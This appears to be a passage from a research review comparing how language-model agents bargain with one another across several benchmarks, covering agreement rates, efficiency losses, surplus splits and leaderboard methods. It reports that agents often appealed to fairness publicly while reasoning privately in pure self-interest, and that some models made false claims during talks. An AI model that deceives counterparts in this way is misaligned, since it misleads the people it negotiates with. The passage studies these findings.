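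Players could still agree after a low first offer because the second player could make a counteroffer. When Claude 2.1 played against GPT-4, each first made offers that favoured itself, but the gaps between successive offers shrank as the game went on. Bianchi and colleagues also found that GPT-4's prices in the buyer-seller game tended to follow the midpoint of the last two offers, a pattern that closes almost any gap regardless of what either side considers fair.

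As buyer, GPT-4 sometimes responded to the seller's opening price with a higher one, which made no sense. It did so in 41% of games when the object was worth roughly ten times as much to the buyer as it cost to produce, and in 11% of games in the ordinary version.

The share GPT-4 would accept also varied with the setup. In the classical ultimatum game, where player 2 can only accept or reject one offer, GPT-4 accepted almost any positive amount and sometimes named the game in its reasoning. When the researchers added one more turn, the final decision was logically the same, but GPT-4 became less likely to accept as the offer became less equal. The size of the sum mattered too. When GPT-4 played itself for $10 billion, player 1 ended up with nearly 79%. A company that tested a vendor's model on a $100 split would therefore have learned little about how the model would divide a large contract.

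Instructions to bargain aggressively did cause impasses, even between two copies of the same model. The researchers told GPT-4, playing second against an ordinary GPT-4, to be cunning and to humiliate its opponent. It then won 82% of the decisive ultimatum games, whereas without the instruction it almost never got more than half the money. Its average payoff stayed at about $49, because games that ended without agreement offset its larger shares in the others. Pairs from different developers had mostly avoided such impasses when they played without the instruction.

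### Mistakes, and deals that should not have happened

GPT-3.5 often misunderstood the games. In 20% of its buyer-seller games, it treated selling for exactly 40, its own cost, as its goal, apparently because the prompt mentioned that number. In one ultimatum game, GPT-4 offered an equal split, and GPT-3.5, which had no money, responded by proposing that both players contribute $50. GPT-4 corrected the mistake twice but raised its offer each time and ended up giving away $70. In another game, GPT-3.5 proposed an equally impossible trade and Claude 2.1 accepted it.

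Some games also ended for reasons unrelated to the terms, because the software stopped play as soon as an agent broke the required format, for example by using the wrong labels. Depending on the scoring, these games would either count as failures or be left out of the averages. Bianchi and colleagues had rewritten the prompts to reduce Claude's formatting errors, and they excluded Llama 2 70B because it had trouble following the instructions. The Llama 2 models also failed the entry test for the lease negotiations.

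The other two games are less useful for measuring wasted value. In the resource exchange, each player tries to maximize its total number of units, and a trade only moves units from one player to the other, so there is no surplus to lose by walking away. The second player usually gained a little from the first, on average up to 2.45 units on a starting stock of 30. GPT-4 sometimes offered 10 units of X for 3 of Y to "diversify", although diversifying has no value under these rules.

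For the buyer-seller game, Bianchi and colleagues report prices but not how often the players failed to agree. Most pairs settled below the midpoint of 50, and GPT-4 as buyer paid about 41 on average. The researchers then reversed the values, so that the object cost the seller 60 and was worth 40 to the buyer. The players should have walked away, since no price could benefit both, but the buyers paid more than 40 on average. A high agreement rate in the ordinary game might therefore reflect a general tendency to close deals as much as skill at finding good ones.

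### How far self-play predicted cross-play

Researchers also used self-play, in which a model plays against a copy of itself, to improve models as negotiators. Bianchi and colleagues cite a 2023 project in which models practised buyer-seller bargaining this way and learned from an AI's feedback. How well this practice carries over to bargaining with a different model depends on how closely that resembles bargaining with a copy.

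In the lease negotiations, self-play results only partly resembled cross-play results. Over all games, the five models ranked in nearly the same order in both, with Claude 2 first, GPT-3.5 second and Command third. But their soft agreement rates ranged from 19% to 61% in self-play and only from 42% to 50% in cross-play. Self-play therefore greatly exaggerated how much a company's choice of model would affect its chance of a deal with an unknown counterpart.

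Self-play was a poorer guide to particular pairs, which had to be tested directly. For the ten pairs in the competitive games, the correlation between the two models' average self-play agreement rate and their cross-play rate is about 0.5, so self-play accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation. Sampling noise explains part of the rest. Copies of GPT-4 agreed with each other 55% of the time, but GPT-4 agreed 61% of the time with Command, whose own copies agreed only 25% of the time, and 44% of the time with GPT-3.5, whose copies agreed 48% of the time.

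## Alternating offers with a cost of delay

In the early arenas, a deal in the last round scored as well as a deal in the first. Liang and Xu penalize each extra round. Their agents negotiate both a quantity and a payment, so they can agree on inefficient terms. The study's 9,840 negotiations include 1,440 between the flagship models of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

### One negotiation, step by step

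A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate a contract with two terms, a quantity q and a total payment T. The buyer has to order before it knows how many customers will come, and it gets nothing for unsold units. The profits are

buyer's profit = 60 × E[min(D, q)] − T

seller's profit = T − 30q

Here D is customer demand, and E[min(D, q)] is the number of units the buyer can expect to sell. Demand averages 80 units for a high-demand buyer and 40 for a low-demand one, with a standard deviation of 10 for both. Only the buyer knows its type, but the seller knows that both types are equally likely.

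The payment moves money from one side to the other, so the joint surplus depends only on the quantity. It is largest when the order equals average demand. A high-demand buyer that orders 80 units can expect to sell about 76 of them, for a joint surplus of $2,161. For a low-demand buyer, the best order is 40 units, and the surplus is $961. If the high-demand buyer orders only 60 units, the surplus drops to $1,795, an efficiency of 83%.

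Suppose a high-demand buyer opens by offering $2,700 for 80 units, which would leave the buyer $1,861 and the seller $300. The seller refuses and asks for $3,600. The buyer refuses and offers $3,200, which the seller accepts in round three. The buyer makes $1,361 and the seller $800, so efficiency is 100% before discounting. With discount factors of 0.9 per round, the two rounds of delay reduce the deal to 81% of its value. Signing for 60 units in round one would have kept 83%. When delay reduces the value of a deal, an agent can therefore do better by accepting a slightly wrong quantity than by spending two rounds correcting it.

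On each turn, an agent writes a short message to the other side and some private reasoning. The prompts give the payoff formulas, both discount factors and the ten-round limit, and include an instruction not to accept a loss. Both sides get nothing if they don't reach a deal. Each pairing of models plays 240 negotiations, 15 in each of 16 conditions that vary the buyer's type, who goes first and how patient each side is.

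Format errors caused false impasses in the early arenas, but they are less of a concern here because an agent accepts by filling in a fixed field, and another model then extracts the terms. Liang and Xu checked 300 negotiations with a second model from a different developer, and the two models agreed in every case on whether there was a deal.

The benchmark builds on a 2015 model by Qi Feng, Guoming Lai and Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu. The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and draws sensible conclusions from the other's offers. If the buyer goes first, the seller accepts the buyer's offer at once. If the seller goes first, a high-demand buyer accepts, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts. Agents playing this equilibrium would need 1.25 rounds on average and keep 96.4% of the surplus after discounting.

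### Copies of the same model

Liang and Xu first had nine models bargain with their own copies. Only 24 of these 2,160 negotiations ended in impasse, and the agreement rates imply that 22 of the 24 were between copies of GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4o-mini also signed the most loss-making deals, at 36%. The flagship models reached agreement every time and signed no loss-making deals.

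| Model | Rounds | Efficiency | Discounted efficiency | Buyer's share of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.68 | 98.2% | 76.9% | 37.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 3.31 | 99.8% | about 68% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 3.75 | 98.7% | 50.8% | 91.4% |

(Gemini's discounted figure follows from the average for the three flagships, which is 65.3%.)

These models lose far more to delay than to bad terms. Qwen's 50.8% makes it look slower than it is, because the buyer gets 91% of the surplus when two copies of Qwen bargain, and in half the conditions the buyer loses more than the seller by waiting. When both discount factors are 0.9, the average number of rounds implies discounted efficiencies of roughly 75% for GPT, 70% for Gemini and 74% for Qwen.

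The models bargain faster when delay costs more, but still not fast enough. The nine models took an average of 2.63 rounds when the buyer kept 40% of its profit per round and 3.39 when both sides kept 90%. When Liang and Xu removed discounting, the average rose to 4.02.

The extra rounds did not lead to better terms, since undiscounted efficiency was 95% with or without discounting. Similarly, GPT-5.2 took 2.95 rounds with low reasoning effort and 2.53 with high effort, with no significant change in undiscounted efficiency. The models apparently spent most of the added time bargaining over price. People can bargain faster. Liang and Xu cite a 2021 experiment by Andrew Davis and Kyle Hyndman in which people with private information usually agreed with little delay.

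Both sides' prompts stated that the proposer gets a larger share of the surplus than the responder, which may have delayed agreement. Under Rubinstein's formula, this advantage is small when both sides are patient, but an agent that takes the statement literally has a reason to reject every offer and make its own. All the prompt variations in the study kept the statement.

A company can also change its agent's pace by telling it to be more or less patient than the company is. With a true discount factor of 0.9, five of the nine models earned more as buyers when their prompts gave a lower figure. GPT-5-mini gained $234 per negotiation on average with a figure of 0.7. As sellers, all nine did best on average with the true figure.

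### Flagships from different developers

All 1,440 negotiations between different flagships ended in a deal. Each pair had no failures in 480 attempts, so its true failure rate under these rules is probably below 0.6%. Any mismatch penalty must come from delay or poor terms. The table gives undiscounted efficiency for every combination of seller and buyer, with self-play on the diagonal.

| | GPT buys | Gemini buys | Qwen buys |
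|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT sells** | 98.2% | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| **Gemini sells** | 97.9% | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| **Qwen sells** | 91.9% | 94.0% | 98.7% |

Averaged over both role orders, GPT and Gemini reach 98.7%, Gemini and Qwen reach 96.5%, and GPT and Qwen reach 95.1%. Subtracting these from the self-play averages gives the mismatch penalties below, which are listed with those for the one same-developer pair Liang and Xu tested. The discounted penalties are given in whole points because Gemini's self-play figure is approximate.

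| Pair | Penalty (points) | Penalty after discounting (points) | Extra rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini | −0.7 | −4 | −0.3 |
| GPT and Gemini | 0.3 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Gemini and Qwen | 2.8 | −2 | 0.0 |
| GPT and Qwen | 3.3 | −2 | 0.0 |

Liang and Xu's significance test for the OpenAI pair implies that its undiscounted penalty has a standard error of about 0.65 points. If outcomes vary about as much in the other pairs, the two penalties involving Qwen are too large to be due to chance, but the GPT and Gemini penalty could easily be. The penalty amounts to about $48 per negotiation for GPT and Qwen and $38 for Gemini and Qwen, out of an average possible surplus of $1,561.

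Nearly all of this loss comes from the two cells where Qwen sells to another developer's model. The main problem was the quantity, since every negotiation ended in a deal and only three of the 1,440 deals (all with Qwen selling) made a loss for either side. Qwen achieves 98.7% when it sells to its own copy, so a weakness in selling cannot be the whole explanation, although Liang and Xu attribute the loss to Qwen as a seller, whoever the buyer is.

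Self-play hides the problem because a Qwen seller always faces a Qwen buyer, which bargains for longer than GPT or Gemini. Two copies of Qwen take 3.75 rounds, whereas GPT buys from Qwen in 2.24 rounds and Gemini in 2.35. Perhaps Qwen offers such a good price that the other models accept before either model has corrected the quantity.

Suppose Qwen offers 60 units, halfway between the two best quantities, for $33 each. (In self-play, sellers who went first proposed 60.5 units on average across all nine models.) A high-demand buyer that accepts makes about $1,615. If it asked for 80 units instead and left the seller the same $180 profit, it would make $1,981, but one round later. That delayed profit is worth $1,783 to a buyer with a discount factor of 0.9, $1,386 to one with 0.7 and $792 to one with 0.4, so only the most patient buyer gains by correcting the quantity. This explanation is a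 guess, which the quantities proposed in each round could confirm or rule out.

The same-developer pair shows no sign of a clash and saves some time, but this is weak evidence that a shared developer helps, because the models differ in strength.

### Delay in one role order, poor terms in the other

According to the theory section, two agents with different standards should stall when their claims add up to more than the whole, and agree quickly when they swap roles. Self-play gives a rough measure of each model's standard. A GPT seller keeps 62% of the surplus against a copy of itself, and a Qwen buyer keeps 91% against its copy. If both held out for these shares, their claims would total about 154%. With Qwen selling and GPT buying, the claims would total 47%.

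| Seller | Buyer | Combined claims | Rounds | Efficiency | Discounted efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Qwen | 154% | 4.13 | 98.4% | 57.1% |
| Gemini | Qwen | 138% | 4.70 | 99.0% | 51.8% |
| GPT | Gemini | 116% | 3.80 | 99.6% | 63.2% |
| Gemini | GPT | 84% | 2.79 | 97.9% | 73.2% |
| Qwen | Gemini | 63% | 2.35 | 94.0% | 71.3% |
| Qwen | GPT | 47% | 2.24 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

The pattern fits the prediction well. In all three cases where the claims exceed 100%, the two models take longer to agree than either does with its own copy. When Qwen sells and the claims fall well short of 100%, the models agree faster than either does with its own copy. The slow negotiations end with nearly perfect quantities, while the quick ones lose up to 8% of the surplus to poor terms.

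This explains why the two Qwen pairs have a positive penalty before discounting and a slightly negative one after it. Reversing the roles greatly changes the number of rounds, but the gains in one order cancel the losses in the other. In the theory section's example, matched pairs agreed at once, so a mixed pair could only lose time. In practice, two copies of the same model also haggle, so a mixed pair can reach agreement sooner than they do.

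Six pairings of three models are too few to establish a rule, and Qwen appears in four of them. Which model is buying predicts the number of rounds almost as well as the combined claims do, because GPT is the fastest buyer and Qwen the slowest, whichever model is selling. The round counts are safer evidence on delay than the discounted figures, which also depend on the split.

A self-play share may also reflect habit or the prompt more than any idea of fairness. The buyer's prompt presents knowing its own demand as a "private advantage", and the seller's prompt presents not knowing the buyer's demand as a disadvantage. A model strongly influenced by this wording might ask for a lot as the buyer and settle for little as the seller, as Qwen does.

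### Who gets the surplus

The choice of model affects how the surplus is divided far more than how much of it is wasted. This table gives the buyer's share in each pairing.

| | GPT buys | Gemini buys | Qwen buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT sells** | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| **Gemini sells** | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| **Qwen sells** | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Reversing the roles moves the buyer's share by 7 points for GPT and Qwen, 11 for GPT and Gemini, and 18 for Gemini and Qwen. In the last pair, the seller makes $587 on average if it uses Gemini and $315 if it uses Qwen. The $273 difference is about seven times the $38 the pair wastes through mismatch.

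Liang and Xu rank Gemini as the strongest buyer in mixed pairs, with an average share of 67% compared with 60% for Qwen. But Gemini's average includes purchases from Qwen, the softest seller, while Qwen's does not because mixed pairs exclude Qwen buying from itself. When both buy from GPT, Qwen gets 59% and Gemini 54%. Qwen is therefore the toughest buyer of the three as well as the softest seller, a difference that would be lost in a ranking averaged over both roles.

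Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one did better in both roles. A GPT-5.2 seller made $931 from a GPT-5-mini buyer, while a GPT-5-mini seller made $680 from a GPT-5.2 buyer. Reversing the roles changed the buyer's share by 17 points, almost as much as in the most lopsided pair of models from different developers. A company that upgrades its agent can therefore gain or lose about as much as one that switches developers.

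### Opening offers, concessions and patience

The models' private reasoning may explain some of these differences. Gemini works out what the two discount factors imply, then opens by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus. As a buyer, it typically proposes a quantity close to the best one, at a price only 4% to 6% above the seller's cost. GPT reasons about fair splits and covering costs. Qwen shows little reasoning, and as a seller it tends to respond with its cost plus a modest markup.

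The models also differed in how much they conceded. As a buyer, Gemini raised its price by $7.60 a unit when the seller was more patient, but by only $2.10 when Gemini was more patient. Qwen raised its price by $5.50 to $6.70 in every condition. As a seller, GPT lowered its price the most. Qwen barely lowered its price, perhaps because it started so close to cost.

Outcomes between Qwen models also depended less on what the seller believed about the buyer. In one variation, Liang and Xu told sellers that the chance of a high-demand buyer was 30%, 50% or 70%. A higher chance should make a seller ask for more. When copies of Google's models bargained with each other, the buyer's share fell from 31% to 19% as the chance rose. It fell from 28% to 20% between copies of OpenAI's models and stayed near 70% between copies of Alibaba's Qwen models.

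Agents often appealed to fairness as a tactic. In 56% of turns, an agent appealed to fairness in public while its private reasoning was purely self-interested, according to a language model that Liang and Xu used to classify the turns. The rate was 39% for OpenAI's models, 63% to 73% for Google's and 51% to 59% for Alibaba's, depending on the role. Liang and Xu treat these labels as exploratory because no human annotators checked them. If they are roughly right, a model's appeals to fairness are a poor guide to what it will accept.

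The division also stayed closer to equal than the equilibrium predicts. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, the buyer's equilibrium share of the surplus was 13%, but buyers got 40% in self-play and 46% in cross-developer pairs. When the buyer was much more patient, the equilibrium share was 91%, but buyers got 71% in self-play and 81% in cross-developer pairs. The models took account of patience, but their shares changed less than half as much as the equilibrium for self-interested players predicts.

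This pull toward the middle does not mean that the developers' models share an equal-split norm. When both sides were equally patient, the buyer's share averaged 51.5% across the nine models, but it was 39% between copies of GPT-5.2, 56% between copies of Gemini and 90% between copies of Qwen.

Most of the differences between developers' models do not depend on what the agents write to each other. When Liang and Xu repeated the self-play experiment with numbers only, the buyer's share barely changed for GPT-5.2 (40%) or Qwen (91%), and fell by about four percentage points for Gemini, to 50%. All three flagship models still reached agreement every time.

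Without messages, agreement across all nine models fell by 2.5 points to 96.4%, and efficiency fell by 2.6 points to 92.8%. The effect was larger for weaker models. Efficiency between copies of GPT-4o-mini, for example, fell by ten points. Liang and Xu did not run mixed pairs without messages, so it is unclear whether conversation prevents conflict between models that expect different shares.

### Conditions that made agreement easy

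Several features of the design made impasse unlikely. Neither side had an outside option, so any profit was better than walking away. Both sides knew each other's discount factors and the seller's cost, which companies normally keep private. The ten-round limit also left plenty of time. Negotiations between a Gemini seller and a Qwen buyer took 4.7 rounds on average, so some would probably have run out of time under Zhu and colleagues' limit of six.

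The buyer's private information was a mild obstacle too. An equal split requires a price of $43.50 a unit for a high-demand buyer and $42 for a low-demand one, so a seller who asked for $43 would come close in either case. A high-demand buyer also has little reason to pose as a low-demand one. It would gain $239 from its hidden extra demand but give up its share of $1,200 in additional surplus, so it would profit only if it expected that share to be less than 20%. In Roth and Murnighan's experiments with people, by contrast, what each side knew determined whether they could use the equal-money standard at all.

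Both sides also count their profits in dollars, so the game leaves no room for the clash between equal tokens and equal money.

The study used one set of prompts with no assigned personalities, and it included no models from Anthropic, Meta or xAI. Liang and Xu caution that the particular shares and rankings hold only for the versions they tested. They expect some patterns, including high efficiency with late agreement, to carry over to other models.

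### A wider pool of models

*GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) tested more developers in a simpler game. Two players, Alice and Bob, take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that shrinks for each of them at a stated rate. In a sample game, they divide $1,000, which loses 10% of its value per round for Bob but none for Alice. Alice asks for $900, Bob refuses and offers an equal split, and Alice accepts in round two. GLEE calculates efficiency after discounting, so this game scores 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 95%.

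The experiment covered 13 models from six developers, including Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Mistral, in about 33,700 bargaining games. The models played in all 169 ordered pairings, with an average of about 200 games per pairing. The games differed in the sum (from $100 to $1 million), the discount factors (from 0.8 to 1), the time limit, whether players knew each other's discount factor, and whether they could send messages.

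Pairs using the same model were as efficient as pairs using different models. Of the 156 pairings of different models, 134 were between developers, so this mostly compares models bargaining with themselves to models bargaining with another developer's model. It suggests that the average loss of efficiency from mismatched models, including loss from delay, is close to zero.

An average near zero can include large penalties for some pairs, offset by other pairs that do unusually well together. Shapira and colleagues found that compatibility between the two models affected both efficiency and earnings, and that no model was the best partner for every other. As Alice, Mistral Large ranked near the bottom overall, but it earned more than any other model against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If each player picked the model that earned most on average against the other's choice, the only stable outcome had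 both using Anthropic models.

The GLEE games also vary two features that Liang and Xu's main experiments held fixed. Allowing messages raised efficiency by about one or two points, in line with the modest benefit in the supply contracts. Telling players each other's discount factor lowered efficiency by about one to three points. If that also holds for contracts, Liang and Xu's disclosure of patience may have added to the delay they measured.

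Opening offers seemed to influence models less than people. The correlation between Alice's first offer and her final payoff was 0.63 when a language model played Alice against a human, but 0.18 when a human played Alice against a model. This could explain how models with different opening habits still reach deals, but only one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, played against people. In Liang and Xu's self-play negotiations, the opening payment predicted the final one better, with correlations from 0.48 to 0.73 after controlling for the buyer's type. Some of that correlation may arise because a model that opens with a low offer also tends to hold out for a low price.

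The models may be most alike in their readiness to settle. In *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour*, Kirshner, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe experiments in which models acted as suppliers and retailers and negotiated prices and quantities. The models bargained much as people do but were more willing to close deals. According to Liang and Xu, the study found that this willingness raised efficiency but could also make outcomes more unequal.

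Zhang and colleagues similarly found that, against their scripted counterpart, the leading models reached agreement almost whenever they should, but differed in how much surplus they obtained. An agent that would rather accept a poor share than walk away will seldom reach an impasse with any developer's model, but its owner can still lose heavily to a counterpart that asks for more.

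## Realistic business negotiations and model rankings

Zhu and colleagues made agreement harder in PieArena than in the supply contracts. Each party has a private outside option, neither sees the other's payoffs, and talks end after six rounds. Thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Baidu took part, and about 8% of their negotiations ended without a deal. The published results don't show whether mixed pairs fail more often than matched ones, because the two kinds of pair negotiated different cases.

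### A price case and a job offer

In the Service Quote case, a homeowner and a contractor haggle over the price of a job. Suppose the homeowner would pay at most $6,000 and the contractor would accept no less than $4,000. A deal at any price in between creates the same $2,000 surplus, so the agreement rate in this case equals the efficiency.

In Hire Talent, a recruiter and a candidate negotiate salary, bonus, start date, location, job assignment and benefits. The terms they choose affect the total value of the deal to both sides. Suppose the candidate would give up as much as $8,000 of salary to work in a particular city, and placing them there costs the firm $3,000. If the firm agrees to that city and the candidate takes $5,000 less in salary, the candidate gains $3,000 and the firm gains $2,000. Two agents that meet halfway on every issue could miss this trade. SnyderMed, the case used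 for self-play, is a similar negotiation over a job offer.

In a third case, IP License, an inventor licenses an invention to a firm for an upfront fee plus a bonus if regulators approve it. The inventor is much more optimistic about approval than the firm. If the inventor puts the chance at 60% and the firm at 10%, the inventor expects to receive $60,000 from a $100,000 bonus, while the firm expects to pay only $10,000. Efficiency in this case measures how well the agents exploit this difference in expectations.

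When the talks end, each agent records the agreed terms in a fixed format. A deal counts only if the two records match on every term and stay within the case's hard limits. A negotiation may therefore count as a failure because the records differ, not because an agent refused a deal.

### How often the models closed a deal

Each model negotiated SnyderMed 20 times with a copy of itself. In each of the other three cases, it negotiated with each of 12 other models six times in each role, for a total of 144 negotiations. The table gives agreement rates and, for SnyderMed deals, the average surplus as a percentage of the maximum.

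| Model | SnyderMed, own copy | Surplus per SnyderMed deal | Service Quote, other models | Hire Talent and IP License, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 95.3% | 97% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 75.4% | 92% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 96.0% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 92.4% | 88% | 98% |
| o4-mini | 95% | 78.0% | 91% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 80.5% | 94% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 82.2% | 95% | 94% |
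| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 80.0% | 92% | 94% |
| Grok 3 | 95% | 85.4% | 94% | 93% |
| Grok 4 | 90% | 94.3% | 97% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 90% | 84.2% | 99% | 95% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 80% | 90.2% | 94% | 91% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 80% | 81.4% | 77% | 80% |
| All models | 92% | 85.8% | 93% | 92% |

The overall agreement rates are almost identical, but this does not show that the mismatch penalty is zero, because SnyderMed may be easier or harder than the other cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash always reached agreement with its own copy on SnyderMed, and reached agreement with other models 81% of the time on the other two multi-issue cases. The lower rate might be due to the different partners or to harder cases. Self-play on those two cases would help distinguish the explanations.

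The totals limit how often models from different developers could have failed to agree. Of the 156 ordered pairings of different models, 128 were between models from different developers. Even if every failure happened in those pairings, the models in them still reached agreement in at least 91% of negotiations in Service Quote and 90% in the multi-issue cases.

ERNIE 4.5 is the only Baidu model in the pool, so every other model it negotiates with comes from a different developer. It failed to close a deal in about a fifth of those negotiations, but it failed just as often with a copy of itself on SnyderMed. A general weakness is at least as plausible an explanation for these failures as a clash with other developers' models.

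Zhu and colleagues report total surplus only for self-play. Mixed pairs could be agreeing on inefficient terms in Hire Talent and IP License, and the agreement rates would not reflect it.

Format errors were common for some models but rarely prevented a deal. In the multi-issue cases, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a valid final record only about half the time, often because they added explanatory text. ERNIE's records were valid 68% of the time, and the other models' records were valid at least 98% of the time. The Claude models still closed 94% of these negotiations because the software could repair the records.

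A few models also accepted deals worth less to them than their outside options. In the multi-issue cases, this happened in 7% of ERNIE's deals and 3% to 4% of those closed by GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These four were also the worst at calculating their own payoff from the final terms, which may explain why they accepted such deals. GPT-4.1 calculated its payoff correctly 5% of the time and ERNIE 45%, while every other model did so at least 80% of the time.

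### How screening shaped the pool

Zhu and colleagues started with 326 chat models, removed 94 that did not respond reliably, and tested the remaining 232 on a case with no possible deal. A buyer wants complete freedom to redevelop a site, but the seller will not sell at any price unless the site's current use continues. Only 149 models walked away in all six attempts at bargaining with a copy of themselves.

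The next test was SnyderMed, again with six attempts in self-play. A model passed only if, in every attempt, both copies agreed on identical terms, respected the limits and beat their outside options. Just 20 models passed. The researchers later removed some for practical reasons, dropped near-identical versions from the same family and added newly released models to reach the final 13.

The SnyderMed test requires six successes in a row. A model that succeeds 90% of the time has a 53% chance of passing, and one that succeeds 80% of the time has a 26% chance. The test removes many of the clerical errors that can produce a mismatch penalty without any clash between models. But it also tends to remove tough models that fail to reach agreement with their own copies and might do well with a softer partner. Pairing a tough model with a softer one can produce a negative penalty, so removing such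 pairs may raise the pool's average penalty above that of language models in general.

The impossible case removes models that agree to almost anything, and those models might have closed more deals with every partner. The 92% and 93% agreement rates therefore cover only the models that remained. Dropping near-identical versions also removed some same-developer pairs, which would have been useful to compare with cross-developer pairs.

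### What the ranking measures

PieArena's leaderboard extends the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players by the results of their matches. The original method uses only wins and losses, whereas PieArena uses each side's share of the surplus. If model i plays role one and model j plays role two in case s, model i's expected share is

μ = 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where η = θᵢ − θⱼ + γx + φₛ

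θ is a model's bargaining skill, and x is 1 if model i speaks first and −1 if it speaks second. γ is the effect of speaking first, and φₛ is the advantage of role one in case s. If the skills are equal and the other effects are zero, η is zero and each side gets 50%. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, assumed normally distributed results. The revised version uses a Beta distribution, which keeps shares between 0 and 1.

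In Service Quote, the estimated skills run from 0.46 for GPT-5 to −0.55 for ERNIE. Based on skill alone, GPT-5 should get 73% of the surplus when bargaining with ERNIE. The role effect is 0.48 and the effect of speaking first is −0.16, so if two models were equally skilled, the one in role one would get 65% of the surplus if it spoke second and 58% if it spoke first.

The ranking gives little information about failures, because no surplus is divided when talks end without a deal. GPT-5.2 ranks third in Service Quote, where it averaged 51% of the surplus in its deals but failed to close 12% of its negotiations. Grok 3 ranks ninth, with an average of 49% and a failure rate of 6%. When failures count as zero, GPT-5.2 averaged 45% of the available surplus and Grok 3 averaged 46%.

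Shares also don't measure the size of the surplus. If two agents create a surplus and split it equally, each has a 50% share whether the surplus is 40 or 100.

### Why a leaderboard cannot show a mismatch

The ranking equation has no term for a particular pair of models. Suppose three models, A, B and C, split every deal equally, each deal is worth 100, and the agreement rates are as follows.

| | A | B | C |
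|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| **B** | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| **C** | 90% | 50% | 90% |

All three models get 50% of the surplus in every deal, so the leaderboard is a three-way tie. Yet B and C have a mismatch penalty of 40 points. Adding a pair term to the equation for shares would not reveal it, because B and C split their deals equally too. The pair term has to go into an equation for the joint surplus, with failures counted as zero:

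Vᵢⱼ = aᵢ + aⱼ + mᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ is what model i contributes to any pair, and mᵢⱼ is the effect specific to the pair of i and j. If each model contributes 45, then m is −40 for the pair of B and C and zero for every other pair.

With only three models, estimating these terms requires self-play, because the results from the three mixed pairs can be explained with every pair term at zero. Those pairs have surpluses of 90, 90 and 50, which fit exactly if A contributes 65 and B and C contribute 25 each. B and C would then look like poor bargainers rather than badly matched. But when B negotiates with its own copy, the surplus is 90, not the 50 that these contributions predict.

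PieArena's 13 models form 78 mixed pairs, more than enough to estimate each model's contribution. Records of the individual negotiations could therefore show which pairs do unusually badly, even without self-play. However, they would not reveal a loss that affected all mixed pairs equally, because it would look like a lower contribution from every model.

The estimates would also be rough because each pair negotiated only 36 times across the three cases, counting both role orders. An agreement rate of 92% would have a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. Chance alone would probably put three or four of the 78 pairs more than two standard errors from their expected rate.

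The records might also help explain a mismatch, because PieArena's models differ in how often they bluff. In the multi-issue cases, another language model counted 0.03 false claims per message from Grok 3 Mini and 0.48 from Gemini 3 Pro. Models that made more false claims than their counterparts tended to get slightly larger shares. But this analysis covered only deals that benefited both sides, so it cannot show whether bluffing also caused negotiations to fail.

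### Planning improved the deals but not the closing rate

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether a planning aid improved the models' results. Before each message, the model updates a summary of the offers so far and of what the other side seems to want, then writes a plan with a goal, tactics and a possible offer. The other side doesn't see the summary or the plan.

The researchers report significant gains in self-play surplus for six of the 13 models. Their test includes only completed deals, while the last column below counts failures as zero.

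| Model | Deals out of 20, without and with aid | Surplus per deal | Surplus per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 → 20 | 80% → 90% | 76% → 90% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18 → 18 | 84% → 93% | 76% → 84% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 16 → 16 | 81% → 89% | 65% → 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 → 16 | 81% → 89% | 72% → 72% |
| Grok 3 | 19 → 15 | 85% → 96% | 81% → 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 → 12 | 75% → 86% | 75% → 52% |

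The aid helped three of these models on both measures. Gemini 2.5 Flash signed better deals but failed to reach a deal so often that its average surplus per negotiation fell by almost a third. Across all 13 models, surplus per deal rose from 86% to 92%, but the agreement rate fell from 92% to 85%. Surplus per negotiation barely changed, going from 79% to 78%.

The planning prompt may explain some of the extra failures. It tells the agent to open with a strong offer and to resist terms worse than the best it has already received. When two copies follow this advice, both bargain harder, and they have only six rounds to reach agreement. Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they tested the summary without the plan and found significant gains for three of 12 models, compared with six for the full aid.

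The aid had less effect on agreement rates in cross-play, where they rose from 93.1% to 93.7% in Service Quote and fell from 91.8% to 89.9% in the multi-issue cases. More than four-fifths of the mixed pairings are between models from different developers, so a large change in how often those models agree would probably have shown up in these totals.

The averages don't show how results changed for individual models. ERNIE's agreement rate with other developers' models rose from 77% to 90% in Service Quote but fell from 80% to 76% in the multi-issue cases. The aid also made some mistakes more common. With it, GPT-4.1 accepted less than its outside option in 10% of its multi-issue deals, up from 3% without it.

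### Choosing a model as a game

*Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, treats the choice of model as a move in a larger game, or meta-game, instead of giving each model a single skill score. Agents divide a set of items that each side values differently, with discounting and outside options. The paper estimates the payoffs when particular models meet, then looks for equilibria in the choice of model.

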